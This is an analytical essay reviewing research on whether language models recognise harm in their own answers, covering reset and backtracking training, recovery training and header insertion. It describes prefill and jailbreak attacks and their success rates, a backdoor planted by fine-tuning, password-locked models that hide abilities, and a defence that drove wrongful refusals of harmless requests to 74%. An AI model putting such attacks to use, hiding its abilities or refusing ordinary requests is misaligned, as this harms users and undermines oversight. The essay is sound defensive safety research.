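The preference-trained Llama reset in about 515 of its 1,033 answers, while the control gave about 54 unsafe answers. Most of those resets therefore replaced text that would have ended safely, unless reset training made Llama start far more harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models sometimes reset after safe text.

One of their efficiency tests supports this. Resets delayed the first useful token by about a second on average, so the researchers tried lowering the reset token's score. A reduction of 5, which divides the odds of a reset at each step by about 150, removed most of the delay and barely changed safety. Many of the lost resets therefore can't have improved safety much. With a reduction of 20, which divides the odds by almost 500 million, Llama's rate of unsafe answers doubled to about 3%, still below the control's 5.2%. A reduction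 that large should leave very few resets, so the training probably also made Llama's answers safer in ways that don't depend on resetting.

The published examples fit less well with the idea that models recognise their own unsafe text. When asked for a manifesto urging union workers to violence, the control model wrote one, while the reset model wrote "Sure," then reset and asked what the user wanted, before anything harmful had appeared. In another example, about writing fake news, the model had already declined with "I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Dave" before it reset and declined again. Zhang and colleagues present a third reset as a correct response to unsafe text, but the discarded text only suggests that the user write the requested tutorial instead. When a user posing as a film director asked for a message threatening an actor who refused sexual demands, the model wrote the threats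 and never reset.

These are hand-picked examples, so they don't show how common each pattern is. Running Llama Guard on the discarded text of all 515 or so answers would give the share of resets that followed something unsafe. The models almost never reset on ordinary tasks, which shows that they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but not whether they distinguish harmful continuations from harmless ones after the same request.

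More charitably, a reset after "Sure," could reflect where the answer was heading, since a model that has just agreed to write a violent manifesto is probably about to write one. Anticipating a harmful answer would be a useful ability, and more specific than spotting a bad request. But it would still rely on the request, because "Sure," is the only part of the answer written so far.

Prefill attacks raise the same difficulty. Llama reset in 98.9% of them, and their success rate fell from 85.0% to 2.6%. But Zhang and colleagues describe the typical prefill as a simple agreement such as "Sure, I'm happy to help with that," which again contains nothing harmful. The high reset rate shows that the model reacts to a harmful request combined with a compliant opening, the same confound that limited the recovery experiments.

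Jailbreaks that disguise the request might help show whether a model resets because it recognises harm or simply out of habit. One of them, AutoDAN, which evolves long role-play prompts like those people write by hand, produced an odd result. Under this attack, Llama reset in 84.5% of its answers, and 37.0% of its final answers were unsafe. Those shares add up to 121.5%, so in at least 21.5% of cases the model reset and still gave a harmful answer. Perhaps harmful text triggered the reset even though the role-play had disguised the request, or perhaps the model had learned to reset without judging harm at all.

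A signal like this can become tied to the request, depending on where training places it. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained three small assistant models to write a special token during harmful answers and otherwise carry on unchanged, so that the provider's software could catch those answers. When training rewarded the flag from the first position of the answer, the model had to judge the request, because it had not yet written anything. The flag then became more likely in refusals too, even though refusals contain nothing harmful. For two of the models, they therefore started the flag training some way into the answer. The reset experiment had no such minimum distance. Llama Guard's verdict determined where each example was cut, which could be very early if the request made an innocent phrase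 look bad.

### What the failure of imitation says about cost

Supervised training gave the models more than a thousand demonstrations of discarding an unsafe beginning and starting again, but it changed their answers to ordinary harmful requests very little. Llama reset in about two answers and completed about fifty unsafe ones. If it had recognised the harm in those fifty and only needed to be shown how to stop, that many demonstrations should have made it reset more often.

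Supervised training alone had a clear effect under prefill attacks. The supervised-only Llama reset in 66.7% of them, which cut their success rate from 85.6% to 25.2%. Gemma reset in 56.7%, and attack success fell from 53.3% to 22.7%. The models had learned to reset, but they did it mostly when someone else had written the opening of their answer.

This pattern may depend on which requests are involved. A prefill puts a compliant opening after every harmful request, including the many that the model would normally have refused. When the model writes a harmful answer without a prefill, it has usually failed to treat the request as harmful, and a reset that depends on the request would fail in the same cases. If so, supervised training linked the reset to requests the model already treated as harmful, and taught it little about judging what it had written. Nobody has tested this, and the pattern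 could also arise if the model's own answers were less harmful than Llama Guard's label suggests.

Preference training then raised the reset rate from 0.2% to 49.9% without any new safety data. It took only one pass through the data in batches of 128, or little more than a hundred updates. Imitation only makes a reset more likely after an unsafe beginning, while preference training also makes continuing less likely. The small amount of training also has to be weighed against the needless resets. A model that resets half the time on harmful requests will catch many unsafe answers even if it judges its own text badly, and it may take very little training to make a model reset more readily.

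The count of 1,367 pairs also leaves out some of the work. People had compared the answers in each pair, and Llama Guard had checked both and marked where to stop. The researchers also tried up to ten combinations of settings for supervised training and twenty for preference training, and kept whichever model was safest on separate test requests. This is normal practice, but counting only the successful run understates the effort needed to find a training recipe that worked.

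### Naming the fault and counting back

A reset doesn't show what was wrong with the answer or where. Methods that require the model to identify which words to delete ought to be a better test of whether it recognises harm, because it can't do this from the request alone.

*BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025), an early version of this training, taught Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models to name the kind of violation, copy out the offending passage and write a replacement. The training data came from 128,000 generated questions and answers, designed so that answers could turn harmful partway. In a test on 100 prefilled answers that began helpfully and then turned toxic, the ordinary assistant models continued unsafely in 52% to 69% of cases, and the trained models in 6% to 9%.

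*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2025) replaces the copying with a count of the tokens to delete. The model writes one special token for the category of violation, such as toxicity or health, and another for the count, then continues from the last safe point. Software removes the deleted text from what the user sees, but it stays in the model's context, as it does after a reset.

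The researchers built training examples by inserting harmful passages at random but plausible places in safe answers to chat queries. In one example, the answer says that a new vaccine has been thoroughly tested, and the inserted passage adds that some people believe it might cause long-term health issues. Because the researchers inserted the passages themselves, they knew each one's position, length and category. Their formula for the supervised examples leaves the inserted passage out of the model's input. Taken literally, the formula would train the model to delete a passage that isn't there, using a number it could not work out, so this is probably a notation error.

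After supervised training on 300,000 examples, the model went through reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own answers and another language model, the critic, checked them for violations. The model received a reward of 1 for a safe answer or a successful correction. It received a penalty of 1 for leaving a violation in place, 0.5 for deleting text that contained no violation, and 0.2 for replacing a violation with something unsafe, incoherent or useless. The penalty for needless deletion applies even when the final answer is safe, which closes the loophole in the reset experiment. Training each model took about 800 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

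| Training of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models | Attack success, harmful text inserted mid-answer | Attack success, plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant training | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Same rewards, without those for backtracking | 61–72% | 22–25% |
| Supervised backtracking only | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| Supervised backtracking, then reinforcement learning | 3–7% | 1–2% |

The middle column is the best evidence so far that a trained model can respond to harm in the continuation. The attack begins with benign text and inserts harmful text partway through, which is close to the case missing from the earlier two-by-two test. A model that judged only the request should do badly here, but these models did well, even without reinforcement learning. They might instead have learned to detect where the inserted text begins, since it was generated from a different prompt. Inserting harmless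 but out-of-place passages would test for that.

The right-hand column shows the same pattern as the reset experiment. Supervised training worked well when someone else had put the text into the answer, but much less well when the models had written it themselves. Both projects needed a second training stage, using preferences or rewards, to reduce those failures.

Sel and colleagues also blocked the backtracking tokens in a trained model to see how much of its safety depended on them. Attack success on plain harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the ordinary assistant's 24%. Blocking the tokens only in the middle of answers raised it to 7%. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from backtracking elsewhere, plausibly near the start, where Zhang and colleagues' model also often reset. With backtracking allowed, suffix and sampling attacks succeeded only 1.0% to 4.7%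 of the time. How much this improves on untreated models is uncertain, because the four comparison figures match, to the decimal, those that Qi and colleagues reported for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Locating a fault is stronger evidence of recognition than discarding the whole answer, at least about the model after training. A model cannot tell from the request "What do you think about the new vaccine?" that it should delete the last fourteen tokens of its answer. Naming the category of violation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rewards Sel and colleagues list depend on whether the deleted text contained a violation, not on whether the category was right. The results by category, with 92% to 98% of attacks prevented, also measure only whether the attack failed. Training enforces the deletion distance only loosely too, since a model that deletes too much is not penalised as long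 as the new answer reads well.

The experiment provides much less evidence about the model before training. It used over a thousand times as many examples as Qi and colleagues did, each with the answer attached, and then had a critic mark the model's own attempts. That is ample training either to teach a model to detect harm it had not detected before or to connect existing recognition to a new action. Sel and colleagues did not report how the result changes with fewer examples, so the 300,000 they used may be far more than necessary.

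The researchers repeated the reinforcement learning with Llama 3 8B as a weaker critic. Its accuracy on 100 hand-made test answers was 82%, against about 98% for the original, yet attack success on plain harmful requests was still only 2% to 4% for the resulting models. So a model the same size as the largest Llama in the study could pick out most violations without backtracking training when a prompt told it to look, which is used recognition in the terms used earlier. This is a small hint that some of the ability came before the training, but it doesn't show that such a model registers the violation while writing its own answer. The severity counts also suggest that all 100 test answers contained a violation, in which case the 82% doesn't measure false alarms.

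A more direct experiment would leave some categories out of training entirely. If a model trained on labelled examples of hate speech and medical misinformation could also find where a passage of dangerous financial advice begins, the labels alone would probably not explain that ability. If it failed on the new category, that would suggest it had learned most of what it could detect from the labels.

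## Whether a small training cost proves the ability was already there

Qi and colleagues used 256 recovery examples. One could infer that these were too few to teach a model what harm is, so the model must have known already and the training only brought that knowledge out. Training that brings out an existing ability is called elicitation, whereas teaching supplies a missing one.

The inference works only if training is cheap when an ability is present and expensive when it is absent. Bayes' rule shows how the two combine:

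$$\frac{P(\text{present}\mid\text{cheap})}{P(\text{absent}\mid\text{cheap})}=\frac{P(\text{cheap}\mid\text{present})}{P(\text{cheap}\mid\text{absent})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})}$$

If a small amount of training had a 90% chance of working when the model already had the ability and a 45% chance when it didn't, then its success would only double the odds that the ability was already there. There is good evidence that the first probability is high, but the second is much less certain.

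"The ability" is also ambiguous. To recover from a harmful opening, a model has to detect a sign that it should stop, switch away from the answer partway through, and write a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat could clearly write refusals before recovery training. According to the latent-recognition hypothesis, the other two parts were in place too, while according to the new-link hypothesis, the switch was missing. A small amount of training could be enough in either case.

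### Hidden abilities that return after a few examples

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities in models themselves, so they knew which abilities were there. They trained capable models to answer well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good answers by fine-tuning without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four.

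Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter is far less informative than a worked solution. The refusals in the recovery data are long, but they are so similar that each may provide little more information than a letter.

Demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others. This usually worked even when the researchers had locked each area with its own password. The latent-recognition hypothesis predicts that recovery training will generalise in a similar way. Training a model on examples about bombs should also stop it from finishing a phishing email.

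Greenblatt and colleagues warn that natural hidden abilities may differ from password-locked ones. A locked model can follow a simple rule about the password, and its good answers may be unusually easy to bring out because the researchers had trained the model on the task. In a toy experiment, small models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) describes locked models that resist elicitation better, so needing a lot of training to restore an ability doesn't prove that it was absent. Because the ability was present by design in all these experiments, they show that a present ability can often be restored with little training, but not how much training an absent one would need.

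Another approach limits how many parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, which leaves very little room for a new skill.

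Recovery training had no such limit on parameters, so a similar argument has to rest on the data. Each of the 256 triples is roughly one instruction to stop at a given point, followed by much the same refusal. If we count each triple as a yes-or-no label, the whole set carries at most 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which is too little to hold a definition of harm.

### What a few hundred examples can install

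This count leaves out the harmful answers, which the model reads as context and which show what sort of text to stop. Even ignoring this omission, the argument only shows that the training didn't build a concept of harm from nothing. The model might already compute eight things that are true of every training example, such as that the request is harmful, that the answer so far is harmful, or that the answer began by complying. Choosing one of the eight takes only three bits, but the data cannot determine which one the model comes to rely on, because all eight fit every example. Most of them may have nothing to do with recognising harm in the model's own answer.

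It's also unclear whether 256 examples is a small number for this task. Qi and colleagues' test instructions fall into 11 categories of harm. If examples were drawn at random and evenly from those categories, it would take about 33 on average to include every category. With 200 distinct kinds of harm, it would take about 1,180. So 256 examples could cover harm thoroughly or leave most of it out, depending on how many kinds of harm the model treats as distinct.

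Training on a small data set can also teach a model a response that no earlier training supplied. In one fine-tuning attack, Qi and colleagues used a data set slightly smaller than the recovery set to create a backdoor, which leaves a model behaving normally until an arbitrary trigger appears in the request. The model then complied with about nine in ten harmful requests that contained the trigger and fewer than one in ten that did not. The trigger had no connection with compliance before the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning must have created that connection.

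That is a limited counterexample to the simple inference. A fixed trigger is about the easiest thing for a language model to detect, and the model could already write harmful answers, so training only had to link the two. The backdoor therefore shows that a model can learn a new link with little training, as the new-link hypothesis requires, but not that a few hundred examples could teach it to detect something as varied as harm.

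Even training on weak answers can sometimes restore a model's stronger ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on more answers from the weak model, accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. In a later experiment, 200 updates on two weak answers raised a locked model's score on mathematics problems. This happens only with some models and tasks, and nobody has fully explained it. About half of the effect seems to come from parts of the weak answers that a stronger model might also have written.

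Two poor answers can't have taught the model mathematics, so this is a clear case of elicitation. It also means that a little training can change behaviour for reasons largely unrelated to what the examples demonstrate, perhaps by disturbing whatever was holding the ability back. That explanation looks unlikely for recovery training. Lyu, Cai and colleagues trained a copy of Llama on refusals without harmful beginnings, and most prefill attacks on it still worked (*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*).

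### Counting the bits that training adds

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose measuring in bits how much a model absorbs from training. They start from a standard result in information theory. If a model gives the correct label a probability $p$, an efficient code based on its predictions can transmit that label in $-\log_2 p$ bits. A label with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a label with probability 1/1000 takes about 10.

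Suppose Alice has a full training set and Bob has only the inputs, and both start with the same model. Alice sends the first label in a code based on the model's predictions. Both then train their copies on that example in exactly the same way before she sends the second. As the model improves, the labels become cheaper to send. The total cost is the minimum description length (MDL), and the excess description length (EDL) is what remains after subtracting the cost that training could not remove:

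$$\text{MDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)\qquad\qquad \text{EDL}=\text{MDL}-n\cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the weights just before training on example $i$, and $\ell$ is the loss on its label $y_i$ given the input $x_i$. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average loss on new examples after training. EDL therefore measures what the model learned from the training data that also helps it predict new data. Random labels give an EDL of zero on average, because memorising them does not help the model predict new ones.

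The following losses, in bits, are invented. Both models start equally badly and end equally well.

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | New examples, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Elicited** | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Taught** | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

For the elicited model, the eight losses add up to 7.4 bits. Subtracting $8 \times 0.2 = 1.6$ bits leaves an EDL of 5.8 bits. For the taught model, the losses add up to 24.5 bits, and the same subtraction leaves an EDL of 22.9 bits. An accuracy test before and after training would show no difference between the two models.

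The EDL per example also changes differently as the data set grows, falling for the elicited model and rising for the taught one. We can calculate it at each size by treating the loss on the next example as the test loss, as if training had stopped there. After one, two, four and eight examples, the elicited model has absorbed 4.0, 2.6, 1.5 and 0.7 bits per example, and the taught model 0.1, 0.4, 1.6 and 2.9. Donoway and colleagues expect that, in general, each further example adds less in elicitation, while in teaching the amount added can rise at first as the model acquires the pieces it needs.

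*Bits That Count* (2026) measured EDL across several model families and kinds of task, and found that elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Donoway and colleagues also taught models a skill, such as multiplication, and then trained them on a task that used it. Learning the skill first reduced the information needed for the task by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is better evidence than the password-locked models provide, because the researchers compared training with and without the prior skill. It supports the view that when a model needs little information to learn a task, something relevant was usually already there.

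It is harder to say what was already there. One of Donoway and colleagues' toy models, hypothesis collapse, shows why. A learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, then sees a label that only one of them predicts. That single example removes all ten bits of its uncertainty. Similarly, a pretrained model might be unsure only about which of its abilities a task calls for, and one example could resolve that uncertainty.

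Their formal version of this result applies only when there are as many labels as rules, because it assumes both that exactly one rule predicts the observed label and that the rules divide evenly among the possible labels. With a yes-or-no label and 1,024 rules, a lucky example can remove ten bits of uncertainty, but the average example can remove at most one. Recovery training may be closer to the lucky case, because a model that has never seen a refusal in the middle of an answer gives one a very low probability. But that probability would be just as low if the rule were "stop when the request was harmful".

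A second toy model concerns format. If every answer in a data set begins "The answer is", a model learns the phrase within a few examples, long before it gets better at finding the answer. The quick fall in loss makes it look as if the model is learning the task, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

Almost all the text in a recovery example follows a set format. Qi and colleagues quote a refusal from Llama that is 325 tokens long, and nearly all of those tokens are easy to predict once the refusal has begun. Only the choice between stopping and continuing could reflect a judgment about harm. A useful measurement would score only that choice, on a mix of partial answers that the model should stop and ones it should finish. Otherwise, a small amount of training could be enough mostly because the model quickly learns that a refusal may interrupt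 a sentence.

Even then, a low EDL would count against the new-recognition hypothesis but leave latent recognition, a new link and a habit all possible. Donoway and colleagues stress that EDL measures improvement in prediction and does not show whether the improvement came from understanding or from pattern matching. A model learning a backdoor trigger could match the "elicited" row of the table exactly. So far, the framework also covers only supervised training, not the preference training that produced most of the improvement in the reset experiments.

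### Earlier training may already have paid the cost

Whatever let models learn to recover with little training could have come from pre-training or from the safety training that followed. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, pre-training is the more likely source, because a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities then, and later training mainly teaches it which style of response to use.

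Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make this claim measurable. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. If the program can use a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity of task $T$ at score $\delta$ is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)=\min_{P}\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\,\}$$

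The program $P$ might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so the researchers try many methods and report the shortest programs they found, though the true complexity could be lower.

Some of the results seem to strongly support the superficial alignment hypothesis, but getting the best performance out of a pretrained model took far larger programs. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics problems, although none of the three pretrained models in the study had scored above 29.6% unaided. For its best performance, Olmo3-7B needed about 0.6 megabytes for mathematics and 3 megabytes for following instructions. The smaller SmolLM3 stopped improving at mathematics only at about 6 gigabytes.

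Post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, greatly shortened the program needed. Going beyond 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, made almost no difference, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that less than a kilobyte gives access to high performance. Anyone who measured only the finished assistant would find that a tiny program was enough, and might credit pre-training with what post-training had done.

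Qi and colleagues also tested only a finished assistant. Teaching the base model to recover could take hundreds of times more training, or about the same amount. The reset experiments started with base models, but their data and methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the assistants' post-training had included data for both tasks, which may explain part of the collapse. This complicates their result but makes the parallel with recovery closer, because safety training had likewise already taught Llama the refusals that recovery training teaches. Recognition learned during safety training would still predate recovery training, so this doesn't refute the latent-recognition hypothesis, but it does weaken the claim that a model picks up a usable sense of harm just by learning to predict text.

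### Making a rare response common

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line without counting examples or bits. They ask whether training made existing responses more likely or brought new ones within reach. Their framework borrows the idea of free energy from physics. Training favours responses with a high reward $R$, and a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to its original probabilities $p_0$. The best compromise is

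$$q^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $q^*$ gives the new probabilities. Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. If a model refuses mid-answer once in a thousand attempts, refusing becomes as likely as continuing when its advantage in reward, divided by $\beta$, reaches $\ln 999$, or about 6.9. This is the same kind of shift in log-odds that Young derived for recovery penalties. A response with zero probability stays at zero, however large the reward.

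Li and Liu distinguish four regimes. In the first, the model already gives the desired response reliably, and training stabilises it. In the second, called tail reweighting, the response is rare but appears in a large enough sample of answers. In the third, the model can reach the response only through a series of unlikely steps, so training needs help from something like search or outside tools. In the fourth, the model cannot produce the response without new information. The first two regimes count as elicitation and the last two as creation.

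Recovery looks like tail reweighting, which one could test by giving the original model a harmful opening, sampling thousands of continuations and counting the refusals. If the true refusal rate were one in a thousand, 1,000 samples would have a 63% chance of containing at least one refusal, and 3,000 a 95% chance. Many of the original Llama's answers after a prefill did not get GPT-4's top harm rating, but a weak or garbled answer could also miss that rating, so somebody would need to count actual refusals.

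Finding some refusals would show that the model could already switch to refusing, but not that harm caused the switch. Showing that would require refusals to be more common after harmful text than after equally odd harmless text following the same request. Li and Liu argue from theory and report no experiments of their own. They also accept that whether a model counts as able to produce an output depends on how many samples one is willing to draw, because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability.

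### A control with harmless categories

None of these approaches shows how much recovery training a model would need if it did not already associate the category with stopping. One could measure this directly by repeating the training with categories unrelated to harm.

One version would train the model to abandon any answer that turns to cooking. The original model can surely recognise cooking, but it has no tendency to stop when the topic comes up. Another version would use a made-up category of 11 unrelated topics, such as beetles, trombones, Portugal and umbrellas, to match the 11 categories of harm in Qi and colleagues' tests. The model would recognise each topic, but its earlier training would not have grouped them together.

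Every version would use 256 examples, with the same cut points, the same share of ordinary examples and the same number of updates. The stopping sentence should be neutral, such as "I will leave this answer here", because safety training has made refusals easy to produce after harmful requests and hard to produce after harmless ones. The requests should not reveal the category of the answer. For example, a question about how to spend a rainy weekend could lead to an answer about cooking or films, and the model should stop only if the answer is about cooking. The harm version would need requests that could lead to either harmful or harmless answers, which would also remove the main confound in the original experiment.

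Training separate copies on 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 256 examples would give a cost curve for each category.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Cooking costs about as much as harm | New links to familiar concepts are cheap, so the low cost is no evidence of an earlier link between harm and stopping |
| Cooking costs much more than harm | Something already connected harm with stopping, probably safety training |
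| The 11 unrelated topics also cost about as much as harm | A few hundred examples can teach a new category, so the low cost is poor evidence that the model had a unified concept of harm |

Repeating the comparison on a base model would show how much of any advantage for harm came from safety training. A further test would leave some kinds of harm and some of the unrelated topics out of training. A model with a general concept of harm should also stop at the kinds of harm left out, but an eleventh unrelated topic could not be inferred from the other ten.

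Nobody seems to have run this comparison for recovery training, though several experiments come close to parts of it. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trained models to begin their responses with a special token for each category of refusal, including requests for help with crimes, ill-posed questions, and questions beyond the model's knowledge. So training can teach models to refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. But these refusals come at the start of an answer, and the aim was to let users adjust how often each kind occurs, not to compare how much training each one needs.

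*Safety for Whom? Boundary-Aware Self-Distillation for Controlled LLM Safety Refusal* shows how the leave-out test could mislead. The researchers built a set of about 40,000 harmful political prompts and trained models to refuse prompts of this kind. In the strongest version, unsafe behaviour on broader safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but wrongful refusals on a test of harmless requests rose from 2% to 74%. The drop in unsafe behaviour may not show transfer from one kind of harm to others, because a model that refuses nearly everything will also refuse harms it has never seen. The leave-out test would therefore have to track needless stops as closely as successful ones.

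Mathematics is a useful comparison because a model might also detect a wrong step in a solution and fail to act on it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models on computer-generated school maths problems with only correct solutions. The models' usual mistake was to start calculating a quantity before working out the values it depended on. After a very small update to its weights, such a model could detect errors with over 99% accuracy, and Ye and colleagues conclude that the model "already knows" it has made a mistake.

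A little training was enough to bring out the models' recognition of their mistakes, but getting them to correct those mistakes mid-solution was much harder. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on plentiful examples of errors followed by corrections brought no significant improvement. Training all the weights did work, but took so much data that it resembled further pre-training. Latent recognition alone therefore can't explain why recovery training takes so little. It may take less because a refusal can be much the same every time, while a correction has to be the right next step.

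Ye and colleagues also found that recognition was weaker in the case that mattered most, when the model had just made a mistake. A probe identified whether a quantity was ready to calculate with 99% accuracy, but it detected the model's mistakes only about 60% of the time.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models rarely retracted a false answer unprompted, even when they could identify it as false in a separate conversation. But a probe of the models' internal states indicated that they usually treated the answer as true while writing it. Steering those states towards treating the answer as false made the models more likely to retract it, so the link from recognition to retraction already existed before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning increased retraction mainly by making the models' internal judgment more accurate.

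## Getting models to stop without any training

Recovery training changes the model whose abilities it is supposed to reveal. Experiments that leave the weights unchanged avoid this problem. If an unmodified model abandons a harmful answer halfway through, recovery training can't have taught it to recognise the harm, although earlier safety training might have.

The most direct experiments of this kind are in *Any-Depth Alignment*, which Zhang, Estornell and colleagues released in October 2025 and published at the ICLR conference in 2026. They argue that safety-trained models have an "innate" sense of harm that ordinary text generation does not use.

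### Opening the assistant's turn a second time

Before each answer, a chatbot's software inserts a few fixed tokens that separate the user's message from the assistant's. In Gemma 2 these are a marker that closes one turn, a marker that opens the next, the word "model" and some line breaks. Zhang and colleagues call this sequence the assistant header. Ordinary safety training teaches models to refuse at the start of an answer, so nearly every refusal they learn comes straight after the header.

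Their first method inserts the header again in the middle of an answer. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation so far, adds the header and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the user sees it and the answer ends. Otherwise the software discards the copy and the original answer continues. The header doesn't mention harm, and the model writes the refusal itself.

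The second method uses the probe mentioned earlier, so the model doesn't need to write anything. The probe reads the model's internal state at one of the inserted tokens, usually the word "assistant" or "model", and the software stops the answer if the probe classifies that state as harmful.

Zhang and colleagues needed long harmful texts to test both methods far into an answer. They fine-tuned a GPT model through OpenAI's service until it complied with every request in four harmful sets, with answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They then used the beginnings of these answers, up to 2,500 tokens long, as prefills for nine open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. An unaided or recovery-trained model passed if a refusal phrase appeared in its next 50 tokens.

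The results for Gemma-2-9B after a 500-token prefill show how much the outcome depends on the method:

| Method | Harmful answers stopped, range over four test sets | What stops the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | The model's own refusal |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | The model's own refusal |
| Header inserted | 79.2–93.6% | The model's own refusal, after a prompt from the software |
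| Model asked whether its answer was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | Software acting on the model's verdict |
| Probe at the header | 99.7–100% | Software acting on the probe's verdict |

On most of the models with stronger safety training, header insertion worked more than 95% of the time at every depth.

Claude Sonnet 4 was harder to test because outsiders can't edit its header or read its internal states. Zhang and colleagues instead followed the prefill with another assistant message containing only the word "assistant". On one test set, a prefill of 100 harmful tokens had cut Claude's refusal rate to below 25%. The added message raised it to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. The rate stayed at 90% or more on all four test sets with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens.

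A stray one-word message might make a model stop for reasons unrelated to harm. One control would be to insert a different word and count the refusals, but the published comparison of tokens covers only how well a probe works on them. In that comparison, every header token gave a clearer signal than a line break.

Header insertion rarely stops models from answering harmless requests. It stopped at most 0.6% of Gemma's answers on seven ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, and 6.2% on a set of harmless requests worded to sound alarming. The header leaves the model free to continue helpfully, whereas forcing a refusal phrase into the answer is much less selective. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) found that starting Llama-3.1-8B's answers with "I cannot comply with that request because" raised refusals on one set of harmless requests from 10% to 29%.

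### Recovery training reaches only part of what the model can detect

Gemma with recovery training refused about 90% of the time after a 100-token prefill, but only about half the time after 500 tokens. Yet the original Gemma, which had seen no recovery examples, judged at least 95% of the answers harmful when asked about the same 500 tokens. The training therefore seems to have connected refusal to only some of the harm the model can detect.

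The figures aren't perfectly comparable, because a recovery-trained model that stopped at token 600 would count as a failure. But the same pattern appeared with jailbreak prompts, where the model writes the harmful answer itself. Four kinds of jailbreak succeeded against the original Gemma 76.5% of the time on average. Recovery training lowered this only to 62.5%, while header insertion lowered it to 19.5% and asking the model lowered it to 0.5%.

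Recovery training was also easier to undo than header insertion. Fifty updates on harmless instructions cut the recovery-trained Gemma's refusals after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained Llama held up better after harmless fine-tuning, but they tested it on plain harmful requests, which a model can refuse from the start. With header insertion, the probe still caught more than 99% of the prefilled answers after 1,000 updates of the same fine-tuning as Gemma's.

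This evidence counts against the new-recognition hypothesis, at least for harms as blatant as these, and against the simplest version of latent recognition. If recognition could already trigger a refusal anywhere in an answer, and training only released that response, the effect should have been about as strong 500 tokens into an answer as at 100. The evidence fits better with a habit, or with a new link between recognition and refusal that formed only near the trained depths.

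A defender of latent recognition could fairly reply that inserting a header is the small, training-free nudge that the hypothesis predicted. But the header is also new input, and like a question asked afterwards, it may prompt a judgment that the model had not made while writing.

Some of Zhang and colleagues' measurements are evidence against their description of the judgment as already present but "locked" during harmful writing. As answers grew longer, the internal states for harmful and harmless answers became harder to tell apart at the last token the model had written, but easier to tell apart at an inserted header. The earlier text must contain the evidence of harm for this to happen, but the model may not combine that evidence until it processes the header.

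They also traced several internal features linked to refusal in Gemma 2. These were almost inactive throughout a harmful answer, then rose sharply at the inserted header. If recognition of harm had been making refusal more likely all along, but not enough to overcome the tendency to continue, one would expect some activity earlier. This was a single example, though, and the tool for finding the features came from the base version of Gemma rather than the assistant version they studied.

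The most natural reading combines two hypotheses, so that the link from recognising harm to refusing already exists, but mainly at the header, and recovery training builds a weaker copy of it at other positions.

### The request or the answer

As in the recovery experiments, every prefill followed a harmful request, so a model could refuse at the inserted header without evaluating the 500 tokens in between. Asking "was your answer harmful?" has the same problem, since a model could answer "yes" based on the request alone.

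Jailbreak prompts provide a better test, because the model has already complied after seeing the request and the header that starts its answer. If it refuses after a second header, the request can't fully explain the refusal, since it hasn't changed. With AutoDAN's role-play prompts, inserting a header cut attack success against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 90% to 2%. With two attacks in which another language model keeps rewording the request, success fell from 94% to 10% and from 76% to 14%. The model could probably recognise harm in its answer that the wording of the request had disguised.

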